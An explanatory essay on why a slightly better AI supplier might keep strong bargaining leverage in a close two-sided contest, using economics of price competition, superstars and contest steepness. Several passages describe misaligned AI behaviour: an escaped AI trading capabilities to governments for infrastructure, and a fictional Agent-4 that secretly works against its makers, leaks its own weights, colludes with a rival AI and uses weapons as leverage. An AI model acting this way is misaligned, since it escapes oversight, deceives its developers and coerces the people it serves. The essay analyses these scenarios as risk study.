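# Why a small capability edge can keep monopoly-like leverage in a close contest

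## What is leverage in a contest between two evenly matched sides that rely on AI?

Leverage in bargaining is one party's power to win concessions from another that would be worse off without a deal. The only supplier of something indispensable has a great deal of leverage, but the concessions it can win usually shrink once a second supplier appears, because the buyer can threaten to go elsewhere. In a contest between two evenly matched human groups that both rely on AI, each group would accept help from an AI system it does not fully trust, and that system may seek concessions that serve goals its makers never intended. Competition among several such systems ought to limit what any one of them can demand, but it may not when the contest is so close that the group with the second-best AI would probably lose.

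An AI that bargains for itself is hypothetical, but people already plan for it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating an early misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) for helping to make later AIs safe. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests rewarding the AI with money, or with computing time for its favourite tasks. In a war or a struggle for power, the AI could ask for much more.

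### The terms

A *side* is one of the two human parties to the contest, such as a state, a coalition or a political faction. A *supplier* provides a capability to a side, and is usually an AI system with its own aims or the company behind it. The most capable supplier is the *leader*, the second most capable is the *runner-up*, and the *edge* is the difference in capability between them. The *prize* is what the winner gains over the loser. A contest is *close* if the two sides would have about equal chances of winning without the supplier in question.

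*Leverage* is the most a side would give up rather than lose a supplier's help, as a share of the prize. Suppose a side wins with probability *p* if the leading supplier helps it and with probability *q* if it turns to its next best option. If the prize is worth *V*, the side expects to gain *pV* with the leader's help and *qV* without it. A side that cares only about expected gains, and must pay whether it wins or loses, will pay at most (*p* − *q*)*V*, so the leader's leverage is *p* − *q*. A side that pays only out of its winnings would promise a larger share, up to 1 − *q*/*p*, because it owes nothing if it loses.

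The leader's leverage over a side depends on how much better that side would do with the leader than with the next best option. A side that is doomed without AI, but would do as well with the runner-up as with the leader, gives the leader no leverage. Leverage sets only the most the leader can get. The actual amount depends on how the two bargain and on whether each trusts the other to keep its word. Redwood Research treats this problem of trust as a fundamental obstacle to such deals.

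### Why an AI would look for human allies

An AI that cannot take power alone needs people, because people own the data centres, factories and weapons. Contributors to AI safety forums have argued that rogue AIs would therefore try to ally with some humans, and that opposing groups would use AIs too, so both sides would include humans and AIs.

The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that countries lagging in AI may be willing to trade quite a lot for the newest capabilities. An AI that has escaped its developers could offer such a country the technology to catch up in exchange for server farms and robot factories under the AI's control. Patel hoped that no government, even China's or Russia's, would be foolish enough to agree. Shulman conceded that trust would be a problem, but said that some of the benefits would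 be immediate and easy to verify, and that a government that refused would have to consider that another might accept. This last point matters most here because the AI's leverage over each government comes partly from its ability to go to the other.

Shulman's historical parallel was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. According to Kokotajlo (2020), who had already used the case, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies. The case shows that a small force with better weapons can become the centre of a large coalition. It is less useful for understanding competition between suppliers, because the Tlaxcalans and the other allies could get cannon only from the Spanish.

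### What competition does to a supplier's price

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how sellers of identical goods compete on price. An economics textbook from Macmillan illustrates the idea with two shops that sell the same games console, which costs each of them $150. If one shop charges $180, the other can charge $179 and take every customer, and the first then has reason to charge $178. The undercutting stops at $150, because below that price every sale loses money. The result is the same with more than two shops.

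A seller with lower costs than its rival can do better. Demuynck and colleagues (2019) describe the standard solution, which they credit to a 2003 paper by Blume. The more efficient firm sets its price at its rival's cost and serves the whole market, while the rival picks at random among prices above its own cost and sells nothing. Oddly, this solution seems to depend on what a firm without customers charges. *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers* discusses a 2025 paper in which David Myatt and David Ronayne dealt with this by giving the firms a few captive customers and then letting the number of captives shrink towards zero. The transaction price was the same, with the efficient firm selling to everyone at the second-lowest cost and keeping the difference between that and its own cost.

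The same reasoning applies to a supplier that is better instead of cheaper. Say a company gains $100 from the leader's software and $97 from the runner-up's, and either supplier spends $10 to provide it. The runner-up can charge as little as $10, which would leave the company $87 ahead. The leader can leave it equally well off by charging $13. The leader's premium over its cost is therefore $3, the difference in value, even though its software is worth $100 to the buyer. For an AI with its own aims, "cost" means the least it would accept for its help. A runner-up that expects to get nothing without a deal might accept very little.

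The present market for AI models has enough suppliers for this kind of competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reports that about a dozen suppliers share the traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. The largest has 19 percent and no other reaches 16. But a state may have a much narrower choice. The study also measures concentration among the organisations that produce frontier models, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index was around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer, but about 5,539 in 2026 when counted by nationality, a little above the 5,000 that two countries would score if they split the field equally. If the two leading countries are the two sides in the contest, neither can count on buying from the other's suppliers.

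Some suppliers charge a premium today. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records that users persistently pay several times the price of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. The paper attributes this mostly to the cost of switching, along with the tools, serving capacity and contractual guarantees that come with a commercial service. The premium therefore overstates what capability alone can earn.

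### Two views of a nearly equal rival

The claim to test is that in a close contest, the leading AI may be worth more than the second-best by almost the value of the whole prize, so a second supplier does little to reduce the leader's leverage. Each side is buying a better chance of winning rather than a fixed value of output, and a small capability edge can change that chance by a little or a lot.

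Suppose one side uses the leading AI provider and the other uses the runner-up. In a contest where small differences matter little, the side with the leader might win 52 times in 100. If it turns the leader away and its opponent takes the leader on, its chance of winning falls from 52 to 48 percent, so the leader's leverage is 4 percent of the prize. In a contest that turns on small differences, the same edge might win 95 times in 100. Refusing the leader would then cut the side's chance from 95 to 5 percent, so the leverage is 90 percent of the prize. The edge is the same in both cases, but the second contest is steeper, meaning that the chance of winning responds more to a small change in relative strength. (If the leader served nobody after a refusal, both sides would use the runner-up and have even chances, so the leverage would be 2 percent in the first contest and 45 percent in the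 second.) Economists describe a similar effect in labour markets, the superstar effect, in which earnings rise much faster than ability.

The opposing view is that a nearly equal rival should remove nearly all of the leader's leverage. If identical suppliers can demand nothing, a supplier that is barely better should be able to demand very little, since it knows that the runner-up wants the business and that the side can walk away. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) takes a strong version of this position, arguing that frontier models have become a commodity. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in reasoning at a reported training cost of under $6 million. It also argues that a government that holds a model's weights can use the capability on its own terms, since no vendor can withdraw it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and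 Hadshar, 2025) similarly recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, although the aim is to reduce the risk of a small group seizing power, not to limit suppliers' bargaining power.

Grogan is right that holding the weights protects a government from being cut off. But he claims parity only for most tasks, and a side in a close contest cares about the tasks that decide it, where its opponent may be using slightly better AI. A larger problem is that a short lead in time may be a large lead in capability. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress (at recent rates) within four months. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. GPT-2 is not a close substitute for ChatGPT, so the leader would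 have high leverage whether or not the contest was close.

The opposing view could therefore be wrong for two separate reasons. The runner-up may be much less capable than its lag in months suggests, or it may be nearly as capable but still worth far less to a side that has to win.

### What a one-month lead was worth in a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that includes both possibilities. The nonprofit became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which one company dominates the American race to build advanced AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. In the newer scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only a month behind going into 2027.

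By September OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is far better than human experts in many fields and is secretly working against its makers. Tests of Agent-4 and of Elaris's model, Elara-3, give ambiguous results. In late October the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, which he can do because Elara-3 is still running. China, whose hackers had stolen a copy of Agent-4, also freezes its copy, in part because its own model has become nearly as capable. As the opposing view predicts, both governments gave up the strongest model because each had another to fall back on.

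Agent-4 draws the same lesson and looks for customers without a fallback. It reasons that only the United States and China have a "viable alternative", leaks its own weights, and approaches the leaders of several dozen other countries. It tells them that it can put them on a level footing with the United States, and that those who decline will fall behind those who accept. Washington counters by offering 15 percent of American AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, to governments that allow inspections of their data centres. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the conditions and start using Agent-4, because the American offer would leave them dependent on the country they fear. The second-best AI is a poor fallback for a side if its opponent controls it, even if it is nearly as good.

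The AIs also do not always compete. Agent-4 and Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, secretly join forces instead of underbidding each other, and the price-competition argument does not apply to a side whose suppliers collude. Opinions differ on how likely collusion is. One commenter on the LessWrong post *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* expected partially aligned AIs to gather around humanity's interests and the misaligned ones to form a coalition against them.

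At the end of the scenario the AIs divide up the rest of the universe. Agent-4 gets 25 percent of space, Deep-2 (the successor to Deep-1) gets 50 percent, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 got their shares by offering restraint rather than help. They had built up conventional and biological weapons, and Elara-3 preferred a smaller share to a war. Deep-2 got twice as much as Agent-4 because it had more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership. Agent-4's share did not come from the original one-month lead, because the United States had narrowly retaken first place by the time of the deal. OpenBrain's lead had also not stayed at one month, and was already growing by the summer. Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, found the course of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

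The President's decision in October is the closest the scenario comes to showing how much the edge is worth. He gave up the country's most capable AI and accepted a greater risk of losing the race to China, because his government thought neither country would win if the US kept a misaligned Agent-4 running.

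## Why can the best supplier earn far more than one nearly as good?

In some professions, the people at the top earn many times what those just below them do, though price competition should leave a better seller with a premium equal to its edge. In the software example, the leader earned $3 above its cost. Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained these large pay gaps in a 1981 paper, *The Economics of Superstars*. As Clement recounts in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (2002), Rosen had noticed them among comedians, classical musicians and economists, even though most of the audience would struggle to detect more than a minor difference between the first rank and the second.

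### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen's explanation has two parts, one about buyers and one about technology. First, buyers do not accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one. Hearing one mediocre singer after another, Rosen wrote, "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". Economists call this imperfect substitution. Second, technology sometimes lets one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people would ever hear was the best one in town. Recording let people around the world hear Enrico Caruso.

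Suppose a million people each want one evening of music. A recording by the best singer is worth $10 to each of them, and one by the runner-up is worth $9. Copies cost nothing to make. Even if the runner-up gives recordings away, the best singer can charge just under $1, the difference in value, and everyone will buy. The best singer then earns almost $1 million and the runner-up earns nothing, although listeners value the best singer's recording only 11 percent more.

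Without recording, the same two singers earn similar amounts. Suppose each can sing to 1,000 people a night, and many other singers are as good as the runner-up and could earn $5,000 a night in another job. Their tickets will cost $5, and the best singer can charge $6. He fills his hall and earns $6,000, only a fifth more than the other singers, because he cannot reach the remaining 999,000 listeners.

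Recording alone does not create a star either. Suppose copies again cost nothing to make, but listeners now enjoy ten songs by the runner-up as much as nine by the best singer, and have time to spare. If the runner-up gives her songs away, neither singer earns anything, because listeners can play a few more of her songs instead of paying for the best singer's.

Rosen remarked that a concert is better in a hall of moderate size than in Yankee Stadium, so a live performer who wants a larger audience must accept lower quality or give more concerts. Because live music has stars anyway, Perri (2005), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, built a market that meets neither of Rosen's conditions. Every seller is small, and a product twice as good sells for twice the price. If cost does not depend on quality and rises with the square of output, a better seller charges more and sells more, so revenue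 rises with the square of quality. A seller who is twice as good takes in four times as much, but one who is 3 percent better takes in only about 6 percent more. Stars in Perri's market therefore have to be much better than everyone else, whereas under Rosen's conditions a small edge can bring a large income.

Superstars can appear even under perfect competition, as in a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine that Clement describes. As copying gets cheaper, all performers earn more at first. Further improvements in copying then crowd out the least efficient performers, until the best one has the whole market.

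### Stars who are no better, and prizes for rank

Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars can arise among people of equal talent. Enjoying music takes knowledge, and listeners pick up much of it from other people who follow the same artist, so each listener gains by choosing an artist others already know. Suppose two singers are equally good, and each is worth $9 to a listener whose friends don't follow that singer and $10 to one whose friends do. A slight early lead, perhaps due to luck, will draw newcomers to one singer until everyone follows her. She can then charge $1, as the best singer did in the example above.

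You can't tell Adler's star from Rosen's by price alone. The two stars differ in what the audience would lose by leaving. A single listener who leaves Adler's star loses $1 of shared enjoyment, but nobody would lose anything if the whole audience moved together to an equally talented performer. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, whom Perri cites, suggested a related mechanism in which some people gain prestige by copying other people's tastes.

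A star may also earn a lot because buyers have not tried the alternatives. Terviö (2003) modelled industries in which nobody knows how good a worker is until the worker has done the job in public, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Studies of Talent Markets*. Autor (2026) illustrates the idea with films in his lecture slides, *Superstars and Mediocrities*. In his example, a film costs $4 million to make, and an unknown actor's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Studios can always hire unknowns, whose average quality is 50, so competition pushes down the price of films until a film of quality 50 just covers its cost. Each point of quality is then worth $80,000. An actor of quality 100 makes a film worth $8 million and can claim the $4 million left after costs.

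If unknown actors could pay $1.5 million for their first role, studios would try out many more of them and keep only those who score above 80. The price of a point of quality would fall to $50,000, and the pay of the actor of quality 100 would fall by three-quarters, to $1 million a film. His talent is the same in both cases, so the lost pay came from the shortage of other actors whom studios had tried. An untested rival does little to hold down the leader's price, even if she is just as good.

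The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook gave these markets their popular name in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). Perri treats winner-take-all markets as essentially the same as markets with superstars, but Frank and Cook emphasized that rewards depend on doing better than rivals rather than on doing well. They thought this wasteful because too many people enter such markets, each ignoring the harm to the others' chances, and because contestants spend heavily on efforts that largely cancel out. They also separated mass markets, where a star collects a little from each of many buyers, from "deep-pocket" markets, where a few buyers care intensely about having the best. Deep-pocket buyers include a defendant facing ruin who wants the best trial lawyer and a state at war.

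### What television did to entertainers' pay

Superstar theories are hard to test by comparing talent with pay, because there is no good measure of talent. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, instead studied what happened when performers' audiences suddenly grew. If Rosen was right, the best-paid should gain most, middling jobs should disappear and fewer people should work in the profession.

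Before television, entertainers typically played to a few hundred people. The first stations mostly had to film live near their antennas, so each new station gave some local performers a much larger audience. Koenig used US census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets before and after stations arrived. The government launched stations in an order based on fixed characteristics such as population, which reduces the risk that stations went to places where entertainers were already doing better. A four-year pause in licensing provided a further check. It began in 1948, when the regulator found an error in the model it used to keep neighbouring signals from interfering, so the places next in line missed out for reasons unrelated to their entertainers.

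A local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1 percent of all US earners, from about 4 to about 8 percent. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number of jobs between the 25th and 90th percentiles shrank, while low-paid work grew. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent where people could receive a signal. Neither top pay nor employment changed where the regulator had blocked a station.

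The gains for local stars did not last. After the invention of the videotape recorder in 1956, producers could film a show once and send it across the country, and by 1970 the places with early stations looked like the others again. Koenig gives the example of Korla Pandit, an organist who became a favourite on a Los Angeles station. He did not become famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano again. His playing had presumably not got worse, but his audience could now watch performers from anywhere in the country.

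The study is strong evidence that a larger market concentrates earnings, but weaker evidence about why audiences settle on the same few people, because it doesn't measure how much better the stars were. About 60 percent of those listed as television stars in 1950 were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940. This suggests that television widened the gaps in an existing ranking, as Rosen would expect, but Adler could reply that those performers already had a following.

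The stars also did not capture all of the new value. Autor reproduces estimates from an earlier version of the study, which found that a local station more than quadrupled the largest local show's potential audience and tripled its potential revenue. Pay for an entertainer at the 99th percentile rose by about 15 percent.

### Chief executives who are barely better

A chief executive cannot be copied, but her decisions affect the whole company, so her ability matters more at a larger company, just as a singer's matters more with a larger audience. In the model that Terviö applied to executives in his thesis and Gabaix and Landier developed further, companies of different sizes compete for managers of different ability, and each company can hire only one.

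Suppose two companies are worth $100 billion and $20 billion, and one manager would add 0.1 percent more to the value of either company than another manager would. She is worth an extra $100 million to the large company and an extra $20 million to the small one, so the large company hires her. It must pay her at least $20 million more than the other manager earns, or the small company will outbid it, and it would pay up to $100 million more. If the small company doubled in value, the minimum premium would rise to $40 million, though neither manager had improved.

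With many companies and managers close together in the rankings, the gap between the least and the most that a company would pay closes up. The result is a formula, which in its simplest form is

*w*′(*n*) = *C* · *S*(*n*) · *T*′(*n*)

The difference in pay (*w*) between two managers of neighbouring rank (*n*) is the difference in their talent (*T*), multiplied by the value of the company choosing between them (*S*) and by how strongly talent affects value (*C*). Pay at the top is the sum of these differences from the bottom of the ranking up.

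Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* fits such a model to the 500 largest US companies in 2004. The company ranked 250th was worth $25 billion, and the median chief executive earned $8.34 million. In the model, replacing this company's manager for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra salary, would raise its value by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. Yet the best manager in the model earns 530 percent more than the 250th, a difference of about $44 million.

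Gabaix and Landier inferred the talent gap from pay, assuming that companies compete freely for managers, so their estimate is unreliable if boards overpay. They also offered a cruder argument that needs fewer assumptions. If a company worth $25 billion prefers its own manager to one who costs $25 million more, it must believe that the more expensive one would add less than 0.1 percent to its value. Boards judge talent from noisy evidence such as past results, so the true differences are probably larger than boards believe.

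Terviö compared the 1,000 largest US companies in 1999 with a hypothetical economy in which all their executives were only as able as the weakest in the group. He estimated that the extra ability was worth $25 billion to $37 billion a year, of which the executives received about $5 billion. In slides from 2007, he estimated that the extra ability was worth $21 billion to $25 billion in 2004. He also calculated that if all the companies had been as small as the 1,000th, the gap in pay between the top and bottom executives would have been about a tenth as large. The published version, *The Difference That CEOs Make* (2008), concludes that pay varies mostly because companies differ, and that differences in ability matter relatively little to shareholders.

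The main rival explanation is that executives with weak boards overpay themselves. Gabaix and Landier found it hard to believe that this explains the whole rise in pay since 1980, because it would mean that the average chief executive steals about 80 percent of her pay. But in their own model, if careless boards at a tenth of companies decided to pay twice as much as others of the same size, competition for managers would double the pay of every chief executive.

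The historical evidence linking pay to company value is mixed. US executive pay barely changed between 1936 and 1970, which the model cannot explain without extra assumptions. Japanese pay did not follow the rise in company values in the 1980s. Autor also notes in his slides that the link does not hold over the longer run. The link did hold in the years just after the original data. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17 percent and pay by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009, and that both then rose by about a fifth by 2011.

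### What a single buyer would lose

Like any better seller, a superstar can charge a premium no larger than what each buyer would lose by taking the runner-up. Autor notes that when talent is spread smoothly, managers and companies have nothing to bargain over because each has a nearly identical alternative. If one manager is much more talented than the next, she can claim the whole gain from that gap, but no more.

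The best singer in the first example earned almost $1 million because a million people each paid him nearly $1. Listening to the runner-up instead would have cost each of them at most $1 in value. She earned nothing, although her music was worth $9 to each of them. Similarly, the 250th-best executive is a very good substitute for the best one at a company worth $25 billion. Hiring the best one instead would be worth $4 million to the company, so it would not pay $44 million for the improvement.

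High earnings at the top are therefore weak evidence of leverage over any one buyer. If the singer had only two listeners, he would earn $2. The leading AI in a contest between two sides also has only two possible buyers, so it cannot make up for small premiums by selling to many.

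## How sharply does a small advantage turn into victory?

How much a side would lose by going without the leading AI depends on how steep the contest is. Economists describe steepness with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into their chances of winning. They use these formulas to study lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races, sport and war.

### Two formulas

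The most common formula is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. If the two sides have strengths *A* and *B*, the first side wins with probability

*p* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

where *m* is the steepness. The effect of *m* is easiest to see in the odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which equal *A*/*B* raised to the power *m*. Suppose one side is 5 percent stronger. At *m* = 1 its odds are 1.05 to 1, so it wins 51.2 percent of the time. At *m* = 3 the odds are 1.16 to 1 and it wins 53.7 percent of the time. At *m* = 20 the odds rise to 2.65 to 1, or 72.6 percent, and at *m* = 100 they are about 131 to 1, or 99.2 percent.

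The stronger side's chance of winning, in percent, for three sizes of advantage:

| Steepness (*m*) | 1 percent stronger | 5 percent stronger | 20 percent stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 53.7 | 63.3 |
| 20 | 55.0 | 72.6 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 73.0 | 99.2 | over 99.9 |

If a side with a 5 percent advantage wins 52 times in 100, *m* is about 1.6. If it wins 95 times in 100, *m* is about 60.

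These percentages refer to the strength of the whole side, which depends only partly on AI. If AI supplies a fifth of a side's strength, an AI that is 5 percent better makes the side only 1 percent stronger. At *m* = 20, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, instead of the 72.6 percent it would have if the whole side were 5 percent stronger. The more of the fighting, planning and production a side hands over to AI, the closer its chance gets to 72.6 percent.

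An advantage adds most to the chance of winning when the sides are otherwise equal. Near equality, each extra 1 percent of strength adds about *m*/4 percentage points, which is 5 points at *m* = 20. At that *m*, becoming 5 percent stronger adds almost 23 points for an evenly matched side, but only 7 points for a side that starts with a 5 percent chance, lifting it to about 12 percent.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a second formula, the logistic form, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths:

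*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*B* − *A*)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and *k* is the steepness. With *k* = 0.04, a side with 105 units of strength beats one with 100 units 55 percent of the time. With 1,050 units against 1,000, it wins 88 percent of the time, because the difference is ten times as large. The ratio form gives the stronger side the same chance in both contests. A value of *k* can therefore be interpreted only if the units of strength are known, whereas the ratio form's *m* can be compared between a battle and a lawsuit.

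Hirshleifer's objection to the ratio form was that it rules out peace and surrender. In that formula a side that spends nothing on the contest loses everything to an opponent that spends anything at all. If both sides were unarmed, either could take the whole prize with a single soldier, so both would always arm. Yet countries do sometimes stay at peace or submit without a fight. In the logistic form, an unarmed side facing 100 units of strength keeps a 12 percent chance at *k* = 0.02 and about 2 percent at *k* = 0.04. (Hirshleifer allowed *p* to mean a share of the prize as well as a chance of winning all of it, so the 12 percent could be what a conqueror fails to find or carry off.)

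The logistic form also shows how steepness affects whether a side wants an advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a unit of arms costs 1, and neither side is armed. At *k* = 0.04, the first unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit's cost, so neither side gains by arming. If the contest is any steeper or the prize any larger, the first side to arm gains.

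### Steepness as the absence of luck

*Contest functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), describes a way to derive both formulas from chance. In the ratio form, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a luck factor, drawn separately for each side, and the better performance wins. If luck follows a particular bell-like distribution with a long tail, the result is exactly the ratio form, and a higher *m* means luck matters less. The logistic form comes from adding luck to strength instead of multiplying the two.

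This implies that at *m* = 3, luck typically shifts a side's performance by 40 percent or more, so a 5 percent advantage makes little difference. At *m* = 20 the typical shift is about 6 percent, close to the size of the advantage. At *m* = 100 it is a little over 1 percent, so the stronger side almost always performs better. A 5 percent edge is therefore decisive only where little else varies by as much as 5 percent.

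In some contests, the structure itself determines how sharply an advantage turns into victory. Suppose two firms race for a patent by running equally promising experiments, and the firm with the best result takes everything. Each experiment then has the same chance of being the best, so a firm that runs 105 experiments against its rival's 100 wins with probability 105/205, or 51.2 percent. This is the ratio form with *m* = 1, a result Jia and colleagues credit to Baye and Hoppe. It gives reason to doubt that small advantages decide every technology race, at least if the advantage lies in the number of attempts. A firm whose experiments are each more promising could do much better.

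### When the stronger side always wins

As *m* grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, and the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%, however small its advantage.

Economists call this case an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. If one lobbyist spends $1,010,000 to get a law passed and another spends $1,000,000 to stop it, the first wins and the second does not get the money back. Jia and colleagues list lobbying, patent races and political campaigns among the contests that economists have modelled this way.

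In war, the extreme case comes from the equations of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, under which the larger of two equally skilled armies always wins a fight to the finish. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant throughout the battle. If 1,050 soldiers fight 1,000, that difference is 102,500. The larger army destroys the smaller one and has about 320 soldiers left (the square root of 102,500), although it began with only 50 more. Lanchester's second equation applies when soldiers cannot concentrate their fire, for example because the enemy is hidden. Both armies then lose soldiers at the same rate, and the larger one has 50 left.

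Hirshleifer treated Lanchester's equations as the ratio form with infinite *m*. But the equations describe average losses, and in a real battle each shot hits or misses partly by chance. If hits occur at random at the rates in the first equation, 105 soldiers beat 100 only about 73 percent of the time, roughly what the ratio form gives at *m* = 20. With the same percentage advantage, 1,050 soldiers beat 1,000 about 97 percent of the time, and 10,500 beat 10,000 practically always, because the luck of single shots averages out as the armies grow.

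As a rough guide, a contest is steep when it consists of thousands of small encounters, each decided separately, because luck averages out and a slight advantage wins reliably. Luck that strikes a whole army at once, such as a storm, a misread map or a broken code, does not average out, however many soldiers there are.

### Why real wars may be gentler

Hirshleifer thought that in war, a side's chance of winning rises steeply when forces are nearly equal. He wrote that there is "an enormous gain" in going from slightly smaller forces than the enemy's to slightly larger ones, and chose the logistic form partly because its steepest point lies at equal strength. In the ratio form, the steepest point comes below equal strength. At *m* = 3, for example, it comes when a side has 79 percent of its opponent's strength and wins a third of the time.

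He did not expect a step, however. He argued that the ratio form suits "idealized" conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. But in real wars, a beaten army can retreat to mountains, cities or a friendly country where the winner cannot easily follow. Commanders often do not know where the enemy is, so the larger force may be in the wrong place. Victorious troops get tired and distracted.

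Refuges and fatigue mainly protect a side that is already losing, so they affect the ends of the curve more than the middle. Poor information matters more in a close contest because it adds luck to every decision on both sides. It is also the condition that better AI is most likely to change. A side whose AI finds the enemy's forces quickly can use its small advantage in the right place, so the AI that provides the edge could also make the curve steeper.

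### What battles and disputes show

Researchers have rarely measured how sharply an advantage turns into victory, because they can seldom observe how strong the two sides were. Jia and colleagues point out that morale, intelligence and logistics help decide battles but are hard to measure. Strength also changes in response to results. For example, a basketball team with a large lead rests its best players, so in a study of professional basketball Jia excluded games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters. He also excluded games after the end of March, when some teams had already secured a play-off place or had no hope of one.

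Battles are useful for studying this question because historians have counted the troops. Hwang, an economist whose work Jia and colleagues cite, used data on the winner, the loser and the size of each army in 315 battles from seventeenth-century European wars. He randomly chose one army in each battle as the first side, then estimated how its chance of winning changed with the sizes of the two armies. His estimates allowed for differences in fighting ability between armies and for differences between wars. He also used 188 Second World War engagements between Allied and German forces, for which the data gave only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power".

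In the ratio form, the estimated steepness was 0.70 for seventeenth-century battles and 3.4 for those of the Second World War. An army 5 percent stronger than its opponent would have won about 51 percent of the earlier battles and 54 percent of the later ones. An army twice as strong would have won 62 percent and 91 percent. The ratio form fitted the earlier battles better than the logistic form. It correctly predicted the winner in 68 percent of the earlier battles and 84 percent of the later ones.

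The Second World War figures only weakly support Hwang's conclusion that being even slightly stronger is a great advantage. The margin of error on the estimated steepness runs from about 2 to just under 5, and even at the top of that range a 5 percent advantage wins less than 56 percent of the time. For the same advantage to win 95 percent of the time, the steepness would have to be more than ten times as high.

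The two estimates are also hard to compare. Headcount leaves out weapons, terrain and generalship, so if these often decided battles, headcount will look less closely linked to victory than true strength is. "Combat power" includes numbers, weapons and terrain, so some of the increase from 0.70 to 3.4 probably comes from a better measure. Commanders of outnumbered armies also tend to avoid battle unless they have some other advantage, which makes numbers look less important than they are.

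Part of the increase may be real. *State Capacity*, a study of 374 battles in early modern Europe, finds evidence consistent with the idea that money mattered more to military success as new technology transformed warfare. If technology has already made the outcome of war more sensitive to an advantage, estimates from past wars may be a poor guide to a contest fought with advanced AI.

Wars also consist of many battles. If a side that is 5 percent stronger wins each battle 54 percent of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it has about an 80 percent chance of winning most of 101 battles. The chance could be higher, since each defeat also weakens the loser for the next battle. A small edge can therefore raise the chance of victory much more over a whole war than in a single battle, provided the edge lasts and the luck in different battles is unrelated.

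Evidence from conflicts between whole states does not confirm this, although it relies on an even cruder measure of strength. Political scientists usually compare countries with an index of national capability. *The Balance of Power and War* lists its six parts: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is its share of the world total. The standard measure of relative military power is the capability ratio, which compares two opponents' scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

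Taken alone, this would suggest a very gentle curve. But Carroll and Kenkel gave the same underlying data to a combination of machine-learning models, which estimated from the data how much each part matters. The resulting score estimates each country's chance of winning if the two were to fight, and it predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio did. They also repeated 18 earlier studies that used the capability ratio to measure power, and found that the new score usually fitted the data better.

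The formula behind the capability ratio was therefore a large part of the problem. It counts a tonne of steel the same way in 1850 and 2000, and it leaves out skill and willingness to fight. But the ratio predicted outcomes only slightly better than guessing, so even an improvement ten times as large may leave many outcomes unexplained. A government deciding what to pay the leading AI would have a harder task, because it would have to guess how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning a kind of contest nobody has fought. If it guessed too high, it would overpay, and the leader would have a reason to encourage the mistake.

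### Correspondence chess

A small edge can be worth little even in a game without luck. Chess has no dice or hidden information. In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks to think about each move and may use any engine (a program that plays chess), yet at the top level a better engine wins almost nothing.

Correspondence chess tournaments produced plenty of wins before strong engines existed. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of every world championship final. In the first, from 1950 to 1953, 26 percent of the games were draws. The share passed half in the sixteenth final, which began in 1999, and three-quarters in the twenty-sixth, which began in 2010. In the thirtieth, which ended in 2019, 127 of 136 games were draws, or 93 percent. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), written by a correspondence grandmaster, puts the share at around 98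 percent in many current tournaments.

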